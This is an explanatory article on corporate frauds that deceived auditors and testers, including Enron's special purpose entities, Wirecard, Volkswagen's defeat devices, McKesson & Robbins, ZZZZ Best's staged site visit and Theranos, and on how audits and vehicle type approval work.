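# Corporate frauds that deceived their auditors: Enron, Wirecard and the Volkswagen emissions tests

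## What auditors and vehicle testers check, and what they take on trust

Independent auditors examine the accounts of publicly traded companies, and government-approved testers measure the exhaust of a new car model before it goes on sale. Investors, lenders and drivers depend on these checks because they cannot do them themselves. Enron and Wirecard passed their audits for years with misleading accounts, while Volkswagen passed emissions tests with cars that polluted more on the road than in the laboratory.

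Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, reported profits it had not earned and left out debts it owed. It hid much of this through special purpose entities, which are separate legal bodies that a firm sets up for one transaction. The firm can leave an entity's debts off its own accounts if the entity meets set conditions. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved Enron's accounts for 1997 to 2000. Enron withdrew the figures for those years in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in December.

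Volkswagen misled US and European regulators about its diesel cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage health and help to form smog. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen then admitted to a "defeat device" in 11 million vehicles worldwide. A defeat device is a part or piece of software that weakens emission controls in conditions that occur in normal driving. Yacobucci (2015) told the US Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that the EPA had found the American cars exceeded the NOx standard by 10 to 40 times.

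Wirecard, a German payment processor in the country's leading share index, collapsed in June 2020 after 1.9 billion euros in its accounts turned out not to exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for a decade. *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* (Moechel, 2026) puts the damage at about 24 billion euros. Prosecutors allege that managers invented billions in revenue. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, maintains that the business was real and that others diverted the profits, but the presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no sign of that business (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Milliardenbetrug*). The verdict is due on 14 January 2027 (Heute, *Vor Wirecard-Urteil*, 2026).

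### How a financial audit works

A company's managers write its accounts. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines them and publishes an opinion on whether they give a fair picture. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from IFAC, the accounting profession's worldwide federation, sets out the auditor's general duties. National regulators issue their own editions, such as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026). American auditors follow a separate set of standards based on much the same ideas.

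Before accepting an audit, the auditor must get the company's managers to acknowledge that they are responsible for the accounts and the internal controls behind them. The managers must also agree to hand over all relevant information and let the auditor speak to anyone in the company. An audit therefore assumes some cooperation from the people whose statements it examines.

Next the auditor estimates where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, and puts most of the effort there. Textbooks express the reasoning as a product:

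audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a serious misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement arises, control risk is the chance that the firm's own controls fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The auditor can change only detection risk. Suppose the auditor will tolerate an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 12.5%, which requires a lot of testing. If the firm persuades the auditor that its controls are excellent, and the auditor lowers control risk to 10%, the limit on detection risk rises to 62.5%. Few auditors work with figures this exact, and IFAC treats the assessment as a matter of judgement. But auditors generally test less when they trust a firm's controls,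 which helps a dishonest firm that looks orderly.

The auditors then test the accounts. They don't read every invoice of a large company, so they draw samples and collect audit evidence, which consists of the documents, observations and replies that they base their opinion on. Two kinds matter a great deal in the cases that follow. A confirmation is a reply that the auditor obtains directly from a third party, such as a bank that states how much money the firm has on deposit. A management representation is a statement by the firm's own managers that the auditor accepts as evidence, for example that they have disclosed every related company. A refusal to give a representation also counts as evidence. A bank's confirmation is usually more reliable than a management representation because the bank has no stake in the firm's profits, but only if the reply really comes from the bank.

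At the end of an audit, the auditor signs an opinion. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor must qualify the opinion, decline to give one or resign.

### What the opinion promises

The auditor's opinion offers reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence that the accounts are free of material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts, as Wirecard's missing 1.9 billion euros clearly could.

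Misstatements come from error or, if they are intentional, from fraud. Auditors' usual methods work much better against error. If a clerk has mistyped one invoice in twenty, a random sample of a hundred will almost certainly turn up some of the mistakes. If managers have invented a whole line of business and forged the invoices to match, every invoice in the sample will agree with the books, and a larger sample will only make the auditor more confident. American auditors must look for both, and *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, from the SEC, the US markets regulator, warns against the bias that comes from concentrating on error.

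Professional scepticism, an attitude that combines a questioning mind with a critical assessment of the evidence, should guard against this. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024), the current American standard, the auditor assumes neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest. IFAC leans slightly further towards trust. It says auditors need not disregard their past experience of a client's integrity, but believing that the managers are honest does not excuse accepting weak evidence.

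An auditor may accept records and documents as genuine unless there is reason to believe otherwise. Auditors are not experts in spotting forgeries, and nobody expects them to be. They have no power to search a firm, and they cannot be certain that it has given them everything they asked for. IFAC says these limits matter most for fraud by senior managers, collusion and dealings with related parties. A determined board of directors could use these limits to get false accounts past an auditor.

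The audited firm pays for the audit. Shareholders usually vote on the appointment, but the board proposes the candidate. The auditor may also want other work from the same client, as Arthur Andersen did when it sold Enron consulting services alongside the audit. The profession requires auditors to be independent in mind and in appearance, but some people think this duty is not enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of artificial intelligence companies, draws on other industries' experience and calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the firms they examine.

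### How type approval works

Type approval, which Americans call certification, is official permission to sell a vehicle model, granted after tests on sample vehicles. In the European Union, according to the European Court of Auditors, the maker submits a prototype to one of the national approval authorities. The authority accredits the "technical services" that do the testing, and an approval from one member country is valid in all the others.

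During the years of the Volkswagen fraud, Europe tested car emissions with the New European Driving Cycle, a fixed, published pattern of speeds that a car follows in a laboratory with its wheels turning on rollers. The test lasted 20 minutes, covered 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour, and ran within set limits of temperature and humidity. Fixed conditions make results comparable between models, but they also let makers know exactly what the test will involve and program a car's software to recognise it. Some makers also used leeway in the rules to adjust the brakes, pick favourable tyre pressures or disable equipment such as the alternator before the test.

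Much of the rest of vehicle testing depended on the makers. The European Parliament set up a committee of inquiry after the Volkswagen affair, and its *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) found that the maker usually chose the technical service and that authorities seldom objected. Tests often took place in the maker's own laboratory while the technical service watched. Some technical services were partly owned by carmakers, and some sold them advice on emission tests. A technical service that chose to run extra tests would have had to pay for them and might have lost the customer. Carmakers did not have to disclose their emission strategies, the rules by which software turns exhaust cleaning up or down, although makers of heavy trucks did. Some authorities relied on a maker's written declaration to learn whether it had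 already failed to win approval in another country.

The technical services and approval authorities told the inquiry that the fees did not compromise them, and the European Commission had no concrete evidence of conflicts of interest. But even if the fees corrupted no one, the arrangement could have discouraged testers and authorities from looking further. Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that before September 2015 no authority in the EU had searched for a defeat device, although the law banned them, and that no technical service had run any test for type approval other than the standard one.

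Checks on cars already sold were limited. Carmakers did most of this testing too, in their own laboratories and on the same test cycle, so a car that could pass when new was unlikely to fail later. Some member states had never tested a car in use.

The American system was stricter on paper. Carmakers paid their fees to the EPA, but the money went to the Treasury and Congress set the agency's budget, so the EPA depended less on the companies it tested. Carmakers had to test cars that customers already owned, and the EPA ran its own tests, though on only a few dozen vehicles a year, according to Yacobucci. University researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, which neither programme had managed to do. Independent funding and checks after sale are probably worth having for other reasons, but they achieve little against software that recognises a test unless somebody also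 changes the test.

### Three ways to deceive a checker

A firm can try to pass a check it would otherwise fail by tampering with the records or the conditions of the check, or by restricting what the checker can examine.

*Fabricating or withholding records* is the simplest method. Wirecard's accounts, for example, listed bank balances for money that was not there. The natural defence is to get the record from a third party, but this fails if the third party is in on the scheme, or if the firm gets between the auditor and the third party and in effect writes the replies.

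With *staged conditions*, the firm shows the checker something real but arranges for it to behave differently during the check. The firm does not need to forge anything. Volkswagen's cars really were cleaner on the rollers than on the road, and the instruments measured them correctly, so more careful measurement would not have helped. To catch this kind of deception, the tester has to come unannounced or vary the conditions so that the firm cannot prepare for them.

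A firm using *controlled access* hides problems by deciding which documents, sites, people or machines the checker can reach, without altering the records or the conditions of the check. European approval authorities, for example, could test a car but could not read the source code that ran its engine. Unlike an auditor who doesn't know to ask for a withheld side letter, a tester who is denied access to software knows that something is closed and can refuse to vouch for it. Firms may also limit access for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, so the limits are easy to defend and hard to interpret.

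Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, graded partly by how far the auditor relies on what the company provides. Only the highest level would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, which financial auditors have never promised to do. Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

A single scheme can combine these methods. Volkswagen's staging lasted as long as it did partly because outsiders could not read the code.

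### Beyond any ordinary check, or an ordinary check skipped?

When a fraud is discovered after years of clean reports, the auditors or testers tend to say that no normal examination could have found it. Critics reply that they never carried out a normal examination, which would have found the fraud, either because they were careless or because they didn't want to upset a valuable client. People have made both arguments about each of the Enron, Wirecard and Volkswagen cases.

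Under IFAC's rules, the later discovery of a fraud does not by itself show that the audit was defective, since a properly conducted audit can still miss one. But auditors cannot use the limits of auditing to justify accepting less than persuasive evidence, or omit a procedure that has no alternative because it is difficult or expensive. Whether an audit was adequate depends on the work the auditor did and the evidence it produced, given the circumstances at the time. Applying this to a case means naming a particular check and asking whether it was routine and whether it would have exposed the deception.

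Before 2015, Europe's vehicle testers ran the prescribed test according to the rules. Carmakers and several authorities told the parliamentary inquiry that passing this test was all the law required. Gieseke and Gerbrandy disagreed. They argued that the law also banned defeat devices, that nothing prevented additional tests, and that the authorities had known since at least 2004 or 2005 that diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. In their view, the member states had neglected a legal duty, even though each test had been done properly.

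An auditor may accept a document as genuine only until there is reason to doubt it, and must then investigate further. A step that would otherwise be excessive, such as telephoning a bank to ask whether it really sent a letter, becomes ordinary after a credible accusation. Relying on the same document can therefore be proper in one year's audit and negligent in the next, so the dates on which auditors and regulators received warnings are important evidence in all three cases.

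## Staged visits and demonstrations, from 1938 to the 2010s

An auditor can check a firm's documents by going to see what they describe. American auditors had no general duty to do this until 1939, when their profession changed its rules after a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Visits then became a normal part of audits, and dishonest companies learned to prepare for them.

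### McKesson & Robbins: stock that nobody looked at

McKesson reported assets of about $87 million at the end of 1937, but some $19 million of this did not exist. Most of the fictitious amount was recorded as crude drugs in storage and money foreign customers owed for them. The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him under false names. Two worked inside the company, and the third ran the sham firms it claimed to trade with. The SEC held hearings in early 1939, and its findings of December 1940 appear in its collected accounting releases (1968).

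On paper, McKesson bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who kept them in their own warehouses until an agent sold them abroad. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, saw plenty of evidence for this trade, all of it forged or worthless. The American Institute of Accountants (1939) told its members that the auditors had examined the agent's contract, a guarantee from the agent's parent company and a credit report on the guarantor. The auditors had also received confirmations from the five suppliers, mailed directly to the auditors' offices, of how much stock each one held.

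Price Waterhouse's auditors did not go to see the drugs, though this would have been easy before 1935, when McKesson claimed to keep them at its own plant in Bridgeport, Connecticut. They accepted stock sheets signed by employees and checked the arithmetic. They also did not write to the customers, because Coster had asked them not to and the accounts seemed to be in excellent order. Time's *Price, Water-house Pays* quotes one of the firm's men, on hearing the news, calling the imaginary operation "the best-run department in the business".

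The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours. According to the SEC, the auditors spent about 97% of that time outside the units Coster directly controlled, mainly on the company's wholesale houses. That left roughly 630 hours for Coster's units, which held about 30% of the reported assets. The fraud came out in December 1938, and Clikeman, in a history of the case, gives McKesson's own treasurer most of the credit for exposing it.

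Price Waterhouse argued that no practical audit could withstand a conspiracy led by a company's president. The SEC accepted that the firm had done roughly what the profession then required, but blamed the failure on a lack of vigilance. It also found that inspecting the stock and writing to the customers, as many accountants already did, would have exposed the fraud. Checking every transaction would not have helped much, because the same auditors would only have read more forged documents.

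The profession had already changed its rules by then. The American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) reproduces the version approved in September 1939, which required auditors to attend the client's stock count and confirm significant debts directly with the debtors, wherever this was "practicable and reasonable". If an outside warehouse held the goods, a letter from the warehouse was enough, although large amounts called for further enquiries. Price Waterhouse had held the same kind of letter from the Canadian suppliers. The new rules still relied heavily on the honesty and care of whoever looked after the goods.

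### The salad oil swindle

Tino De Angelis exported soybean and cottonseed oil from Bayonne, New Jersey, where his company, Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, leased 139 storage tanks. He borrowed heavily against the oil. His lenders did not inspect the tanks, because a subsidiary of American Express stored the oil, checked it and issued receipts to vouch for it.

The checks were weak. Time's *The Man Who Fooled Everybody* describes how one of De Angelis's men would climb a tank, lower a weighted tape and shout the reading down to the American Express inspector on the ground. Many tanks were empty, and others held water under a thin layer of oil. At weekends his men sometimes pumped oil from one tank to another so the same oil could support several receipts.

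In June 1960 the head of the subsidiary, Donald Miller, received a call from a man who claimed to work the night shift at Allied. Foerster (2024), in *Trailblazers, Heroes, and Crooks*, recounts what followed. The caller explained that the measuring weight dropped into a metal chamber filled with soybean oil, while the rest of the tank contained water. Miller ordered a surprise inspection. His inspectors found every opening welded shut except the measuring hatch, and they found water in all five tanks they checked before going home for the weekend. When they returned, the remaining tanks showed nothing suspicious. A report attributed the water to broken steam pipes, and business went on as before.

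This is the hardest part of the case to excuse. The inspectors had an accurate tip, they arrived without warning, and their first results matched the tip. But they lost the advantage of surprise by leaving before they had finished, and the company then accepted an innocent explanation for evidence that someone had predicted in detail. The company also had a reason to want one, because in the late 1950s all the subsidiary's profits came from just two of its roughly 500 clients, both owned by De Angelis.

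The fraud lasted three more years, until De Angelis lost heavily on oil futures and Allied went bankrupt in November 1963. The subsidiary's receipts then covered twice as much vegetable oil as the United States had. When somebody opened the tap on one tank, seawater ran out for 12 days. Creditors claimed more than $150 million, and American Express settled for $60 million in 1967. De Angelis received a twenty-year sentence, according to MoneyWeek's *Great frauds in history*.

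### ZZZZ Best: a borrowed building

Barry Minkow started ZZZZ Best, a carpet cleaning business near Los Angeles, when he was 16. By 1986 he was reporting far larger earnings from restoring office buildings after fires and floods, work that insurance companies supposedly paid for. The restoration work was almost entirely fictitious and made up about 90% of the company's reported profits.

ZZZZ Best's first auditor, George Greenspan, worked alone. He confirmed the restoration contracts with Tom Padgett of Interstate Appraisal Services, the firm that supposedly handed out the jobs, but Padgett was Minkow's accomplice. Greenspan never visited a site. He told Congress that he had six sources for the jobs, including payment, and asked, "What could you want better than that?" Clikeman explains that Greenspan thought his task was to check that the company accounted for the jobs properly, not that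 anyone had done the work. The accountants' professional body later found no evidence that he had broken its code.

Minkow wanted to sell shares to the public, and his investment bank insisted on a more prestigious accounting firm, so he hired Ernst & Whinney in September 1986. The firm's first task was to review one quarter's figures, which involves much less work than an audit and does not lead to an opinion. The firm never completed an audit of ZZZZ Best.

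The paperwork already contained warning signs, which Edward Labaton, a lawyer who represented the investors, lists in *The Gatekeepers Are Still Accountable Even After Central Bank* (1996). Contracts worth millions of dollars were single sheets on the form that the company used for $100 carpet cleaning jobs, and they gave no addresses. Minkow said that the addresses and the insurers' names were secret.

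Larry Gray, the Ernst & Whinney partner in charge, kept asking to see a site in Sacramento until Minkow gave in. Knapp's *ZZZZ Best Company, Inc*, an auditing textbook case, reproduces Gray's memo and other documents from a 1988 congressional hearing, which let readers follow the deception closely.

On 27 October 1986 Gray went to Sacramento on his own to check, looked for construction activity and picked out the building where he thought the job must be. Minkow then sent two men to find a plausible building, and by chance they chose the same one. Gray's guess therefore seemed to confirm the story he heard a month later.

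Minkow's men got the keys for a weekend by posing as leasing agents and telling the construction supervisor that an important tenant wanted to look around. They put up signs naming ZZZZ Best as the contractor and paid the security guard to greet the visitors as if he had been expecting them.

On Sunday 23 November, Gray toured the building with a lawyer from the firm that represented ZZZZ Best. Their escorts were Mark Morse, for the company, and Mark Roddy, who introduced himself as the building's manager. The escorts said a water tank on the roof had burst and flooded the building from the eighteenth floor down to about the fifth. They showed the visitors parts of three floors and pointed out new carpet and paint. Gray noticed unfinished work in some places, and Morse told him the tenants were responsible for it. In fact there had been no flood. The building was new, and its builders were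 still completing it.

Before the tour, Gray had signed a letter that made the story almost impossible to check. He promised to be the only person from his firm on the tour, to obey the site's rules and to keep its location secret, even from his colleagues. He also promised that Ernst & Whinney would make no follow-up calls to contractors, insurers, the building's owner or anyone else involved. A call to the owner would probably have exposed the fraud quickly.

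Congressmen asked Gray whether he had looked for a building permit or asked the owner about an insurance claim. He replied that he hadn't needed to because he had seen the client's paperwork. But he had gone to Sacramento to corroborate that paperwork, so his reasoning was circular. The share offering went ahead in December and raised $13.2 million.

In February 1987 Gray signed a second secrecy agreement and visited a building in San Diego. The contract called for 610,000 square feet of new carpet and the cleaning of another 172,000. Gray's own memo described a building of eight storeys, and he later testified that each floor measured about 15,000 square feet. The building therefore had about 120,000 square feet of floor, and ZZZZ Best claimed to be working on more than six times as much carpet as it could hold. According to Labaton, the largest office building in San Diego at the time had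 only 525,000 square feet. Gray could have discovered the discrepancy by comparing the contract with the size of the building, without breaking his promise or calling anyone. The share price doubled in the two months after his visit.

A woman whom ZZZZ Best had cheated out of a few hundred dollars did more to expose Minkow than the professionals did. In May 1987 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that he had committed credit card fraud as a teenager. An informant had already told Ernst & Whinney that the restoration business was fake, then withdrawn the allegation. On 29 May the auditors found cheques from Minkow to the informant, and on 2 June they resigned. Investors did not learn about the allegations for another 45 days, because the rules then gave companies and their former auditors weeks to file the required documents.

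Minkow formally admitted that 26 restoration sites were fictional, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Witness Says Minkow Stashed Money, Spent Freely as End Drew Near*. A jury convicted him on 57 counts. He was sentenced to 25 years in prison and served a little over seven. He later became a pastor. The San Diego Reader's *Conman/minister Minkow gets another five years* reports that he received new sentences for securities fraud and for embezzling more than $3 million from his congregation.

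At the 1988 hearing, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *ZZZZ Best's Accountants Cited for Laxity* (1988), Ernst & Whinney described itself as a victim of a well-orchestrated fraud. Congressmen replied that the site visits should have alerted it. The SEC brought no case against the firm, but investors sued it, along with the lawyers and bankers, and recovered more than half of their losses after legal fees. The firm's defence has some force for Sacramento, since few auditors would expect a client to borrow a skyscraper for a staged visit, although Gray should have refused to sign the letter. The defence is much weaker for San Diego, where the evidence was in Gray's own memo.

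### Shows for analysts, partners and investors

In January 1998, Enron led stock analysts through a busy trading room at its Houston headquarters to promote a new division that sold energy to businesses. After Enron went bankrupt, former employees told reporters that the company had brought about 75 people into the room, many of them secretaries, and told them to look busy. Some said they had put family photographs on the desks to make the room look regularly used.

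Enron's former leaders denied misleading investors about the company's businesses. Jeffrey Skilling, its president at the time of the tour, maintained at his trial in 2006 that Enron had been sound. The jury convicted him of crimes committed in later years, so the verdict does not establish what happened in 1998. A new division that had furnished its trading floor early might have looked much the same. Either way, the analysts could not tell from watching people talk on the telephone whether the division's contracts made money.

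Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed that its small device could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In a 2018 civil complaint, the SEC described how staff pricked the fingers of potential investors and put the samples into the device. The device could not do many of the tests, so employees ran them out of sight on other manufacturers' machines and gave the investors those results.

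The pharmacy chain Walgreens, which wanted to offer Theranos's tests in its shops, sent a team to the company in 2010 with a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed Theranos, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Hunter asked to see the laboratory and Holmes refused. She also rejected his proposal to compare Theranos's results with a hospital's on the same patients. Walgreens's managers could not have known that the device failed, but they knew that Theranos had refused both checks. They went ahead anyway, partly for fear that a competitor would take the deal.

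In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and acquitted her of defrauding patients. She received just over 11 years in prison, and Ramesh Balwani, who ran the company with her, received almost 13. An appeals court upheld both convictions in February 2025.

Nikola, an American truck company, published a video in January 2018 of its prototype moving quickly along a desert road. The truck could not drive under its own power, so the company had towed it to the top of a gentle slope and let it roll. Hindenburg Research, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, revealed this in September 2020, two days after General Motors announced a partnership with Nikola. Nikola replied that it had only described the truck as "in motion".

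A jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in October 2022, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. He stayed free while he appealed. Nikola filed for bankruptcy in February 2025. President Trump pardoned Milton the following month, while prosecutors were still asking the court to make him repay investors hundreds of millions of dollars.

### What a visit can establish

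Minkow, like most of these hosts, knew when his visitors were coming, chose what they would see and gave them an escort. The advance notice gave his men time to borrow the keys and hang the signs. The escorts mattered even more, because there had been no flood and the building showed no damage, so visitors had only Morse and Roddy's account to go on. Wirecard's managers later arranged visits and calls in the Philippines for the company's auditors.

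But many of these displays would have proved little even without such preparation, because they would have looked the same if the claim had been false. New carpet does not show who laid it or who paid for it, and a truck rolling downhill looks like a truck driving downhill. Volkswagen's software exploited a similar weakness in laboratory emissions tests. Before a visit, it helps to work out what would look different if the host were lying, and to ask to see that. Nikola's partners, for example, could have asked to see the truck drive uphill. Hunter made a request of this kind at Theranos, and he learned more from the refusal than from anything else on his visit.

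A visit is much stronger evidence when the inspectors choose the place and time. Suppose half of the 139 tanks at Bayonne held water. Inspectors who picked five at random and sampled each one properly would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one bad tank. If only 14 tanks were bad, the chance would fall to about 42%, so a small fraud could still go undetected. Proper sampling matters as much as random choice, because an inspector who lowers a tape through the hatch that De Angelis prepared will find oil in any tank. The inspectors must also finish in one visit or seal whatever they have not yet checked.

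A visit of this kind can show that goods exist, roughly how much there is and what condition they are in that day, but not who owns them. An inspector who found a full tank at Bayonne could not have told from it how many lenders held receipts for the same oil, and De Angelis counted on his creditors never comparing receipts. An unannounced visitor to the Sacramento building would have found no ZZZZ Best signs, but only the owner could have confirmed that there was no contract.

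Carreyrou reports that during an early state inspection of Theranos, staff showed the inspector a laboratory of ordinary commercial machines and kept the room with the company's own devices out of view. In September 2015 a former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to the federal regulator about faulty tests, and its inspectors soon arrived without warning. They found problems serious enough to put patients in immediate danger, and the regulator revoked the laboratory's licence the following year.

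## Enron and Arthur Andersen, 1997 to 2001

Enron spent heavily in the late 1990s on power plants and new businesses that would take years to bring in much cash. Borrowing the money openly would have endangered the credit rating its trading business depended on. Issuing new shares would have diluted its earnings per share. So Enron set up separate entities with outside partners and let them borrow instead. Andrew Fastow, who became its chief financial officer, built several of these entities and made at least $30 million from them.

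Much of what follows comes from *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a committee of Enron's own board. The committee could not compel anyone to talk. Fastow declined to answer most of its questions, and Andersen showed it only some of the audit files.

### The 3% rule

Under the American rules of the time, a company could leave a special purpose entity off its accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity and put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. Equity is the owners' own money, which they lose before any lender does. The independent owner's equity had to stay at risk for as long as the arrangement lasted, so it did not count if somebody guaranteed the investment or promised the owner a fixed return.

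The other 97% could be debt. Robert Herdman, the SEC's chief accountant, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in December 2001 that lenders were often willing to finance a whole entity, so the rule required some outside equity to show that the entity was independent of the company behind it. The SEC's staff regarded 3% as a minimum that some entities would have to exceed.

### Chewco

From 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, were equal partners in an investment partnership called JEDI. Because they controlled it jointly, Enron could leave JEDI's debts off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to move into a larger partnership, so it needed another buyer for the fund's share of JEDI, priced at $383 million. Fastow's group created Chewco to buy it. Fastow proposed to run Chewco himself, but lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose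 this to its shareholders, and the job went to Michael Kopper, a less senior employee who reported to him.

Chewco needed about $11.5 million of outside equity, 3% of its capital. Enron looked for investors but found none. It financed Chewco with a $240 million loan from Barclays Bank, which Enron guaranteed, a $132 million advance from JEDI, and $11.5 million that it described as equity. Kopper supplied $125,000 of the equity, and Barclays lent the other $11.4 million to two companies, which invested it in Chewco. The documents used the terms "certificates" for these loans and "yield" for the interest, so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues say this was not unusual at the time.

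But Barclays wanted security, so when the deal closed on 30 December 1997, JEDI wired $6.6 million into reserve accounts that the bank could seize if it wasn't repaid. Enron and Chewco had agreed to this in a letter of the same date. The reserves left Barclays with only $4.8 million at risk. Kopper's money brought the total to $4.9 million, about 1.3% of Chewco's capital. And if the Barclays money was a loan, Chewco had no outside equity, since Kopper worked for Enron.

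Enron nevertheless left Chewco and JEDI off its balance sheet until March 2001. That October, after press reports about Chewco, Enron's staff went through the papers and found the reserve accounts. Enron and Andersen agreed that Chewco had never met the 3% test. JEDI's treatment depended on Chewco's, so Enron had to restate its accounts to include both from 1997. It also corrected its treatment of a smaller entity it had set up in 1999 with LJM1, a partnership that Fastow managed. Andersen admitted that it had misapplied the 3% test to the smaller entity. The corrections, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

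| Year | Profit first reported | Cut for Chewco and JEDI | Cut for the LJM1 entity | Debt left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | – | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | – | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 95 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 8 | 628 |

Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, told the House hearing that Enron had apparently kept important information about Chewco from his staff. He said Enron had told Andersen in 1997 that a large international bank held an $11.4 million stake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says*. Andersen learned only later of the separate agreement that gave the bank its cash collateral. Fox News' *Auditor Says Enron Hid Critical Info* reported his testimony that if Enron had disclosed the agreement, Andersen would have made the company put Chewco on its balance sheet.

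Andersen's files complicate this defence. The firm charged $80,000 for reviewing the deal. It knew about JEDI's $16.6 million payment to Chewco, which funded the reserve, and traced the cash to JEDI's records. Powers and colleagues could not establish whether this work revealed the reserve accounts to Andersen, or should have. Andersen also knew that the supposed equity came from a bank. Banks usually want security, so an obvious next step was to ask Barclays whether anything protected its stake, and the answer would probably have exposed the problem.

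### Sales with a promise to buy back

In December 1999 Enron sold the investment bank Merrill Lynch a stake in three barges that generated electricity off the coast of Nigeria. The price was $28 million, but the bank put up only $7 million and Enron lent it the rest. Enron recorded a profit of $12 million. According to a 2003 SEC complaint, Enron had orally promised the bank that it would get its money back with a profit within six months. LJM2, Fastow's second partnership, bought the stake in June 2000 for about $7.5 million.

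A seller who promises to buy something back at a fixed gain to the buyer has taken a loan, not made a sale, and should not record a profit. Andersen's auditors could have read the whole barge contract without learning of such a promise, because the contract didn't mention it. A confirmation from Merrill Lynch might have left it out too.

Merrill Lynch paid $80 million to settle the SEC's case over this and another Enron deal, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2004 a jury in Houston convicted four former Merrill bankers and a former Enron manager. The bankers had argued that Enron promised only to help find another buyer, which would have been legal. An appeals court overturned their fraud convictions in 2006, largely because it rejected the prosecutors' legal theory, but it upheld one banker's conviction for lying to a grand jury about the promise.

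Near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, Enron sold stakes in seven assets to the partnerships LJM1 and LJM2. It later bought five of them back, some within months. One was a stake in a Brazilian power plant, which LJM1 bought for $11.3 million. That sale allowed Enron to record $65 million of income from a related gas contract. Enron later bought the stake back for $14.4 million, even though the project had run into serious technical trouble. Powers and colleagues found some evidence of unwritten guarantees in three of the LJM deals, though they thought innocent explanations were also plausible. Auditors could not have found an unwritten guarantee in Enron's books, but the repurchases were recorded there.

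### The Raptors

Enron also owned shares in young technology and energy companies, and it had to report a loss when their value fell. A company can protect itself with a hedge, a contract in which it pays an outsider to cover any such loss. In 2000 Enron and LJM2 set up four entities, known as the Raptors, to act as the outsider.

LJM2 put $30 million in cash into the first one, Talon, in April 2000 to satisfy the 3% rule. Enron contributed its own shares, and rights to more of them, with a market value of about $537 million. Talon could not sell these for three years, so they were recorded in the accounts at about 35% below market value.

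Before Talon hedged anything, LJM2 had to get its money back with a profit. Enron arranged this by paying Talon $41 million for the right to sell Enron shares to Talon at $57.50, when they traded at $68. The contract made little commercial sense, because Enron was betting that its own share price would fall sharply. Enron and Talon settled the contract early, and Talon passed $41 million on to LJM2. LJM2 still had $30 million invested on paper, but in practice it had recovered everything and had little reason to care what Talon did next.

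Talon then agreed to cover losses on Enron investments worth about $734 million. Fastow signed for Talon, and Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, signed for Enron. They dated all the contracts 3 August 2000, although they did not settle many of the terms until mid-September. One of the investments, Avici Systems, reached a record high of $162.50 on 3 August but traded at $95.50 by mid-September. The earlier date let Enron offset nearly $75 million of losses that had already happened. Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why the two men chose that date.

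When an investment fell in value, Talon owed Enron the difference, and Enron recorded this debt as a gain that cancelled the loss. But Talon had almost nothing to pay with except Enron shares. If the investments had lost $100 million and Talon had paid with $100 million of shares, Enron would only have got back shares it had supplied, and no outsider would have borne any of the loss. Accounting rules generally forbid a company to count a rise in its own share price as profit, but the Raptors let Enron do so indirectly.

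The scheme appeared to work while Enron's shares rose, because Talon's assets grew with them. In late 2000 the shares and the investments fell together, so Talon owed more and had less to pay with.

Raptor III was even more fragile. It held rights to about 24 million shares in The New Power Company, an electricity retailer that Enron had created, and it guaranteed Enron a price of $21 on 18 million New Power shares. Below $21, any fall in the share price increased its debt to Enron and reduced the value of its holding. At $9 a share, it would owe $216 million and its holding would be worth the same amount, so at any lower price it could not pay in full, even if it had no other debts. New Power's shares closed at $27 on their first day of trading in October 2000 but had fallen below $10 by mid-November.

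If a Raptor could not pay, Enron had to report the shortfall as a loss. In December 2000 the four Raptors agreed to guarantee one another for 45 days, which let Enron end its financial year without reporting such a loss. By the end of March 2001 the shortfall had reached $504 million. Enron gave the Raptors contracts for more of its own shares, worth over $800 million, and reported a loss of only $36.6 million. The board did not hear about either arrangement.

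Enron's share price kept falling, and the company closed the Raptors in September. On 16 October it announced a charge of $544 million after tax and a cut of $1.2 billion in shareholders' equity. Most of the cut corrected a separate mistake. Enron had given the Raptors shares in return for promissory notes and had recorded the notes as if they had already been paid.

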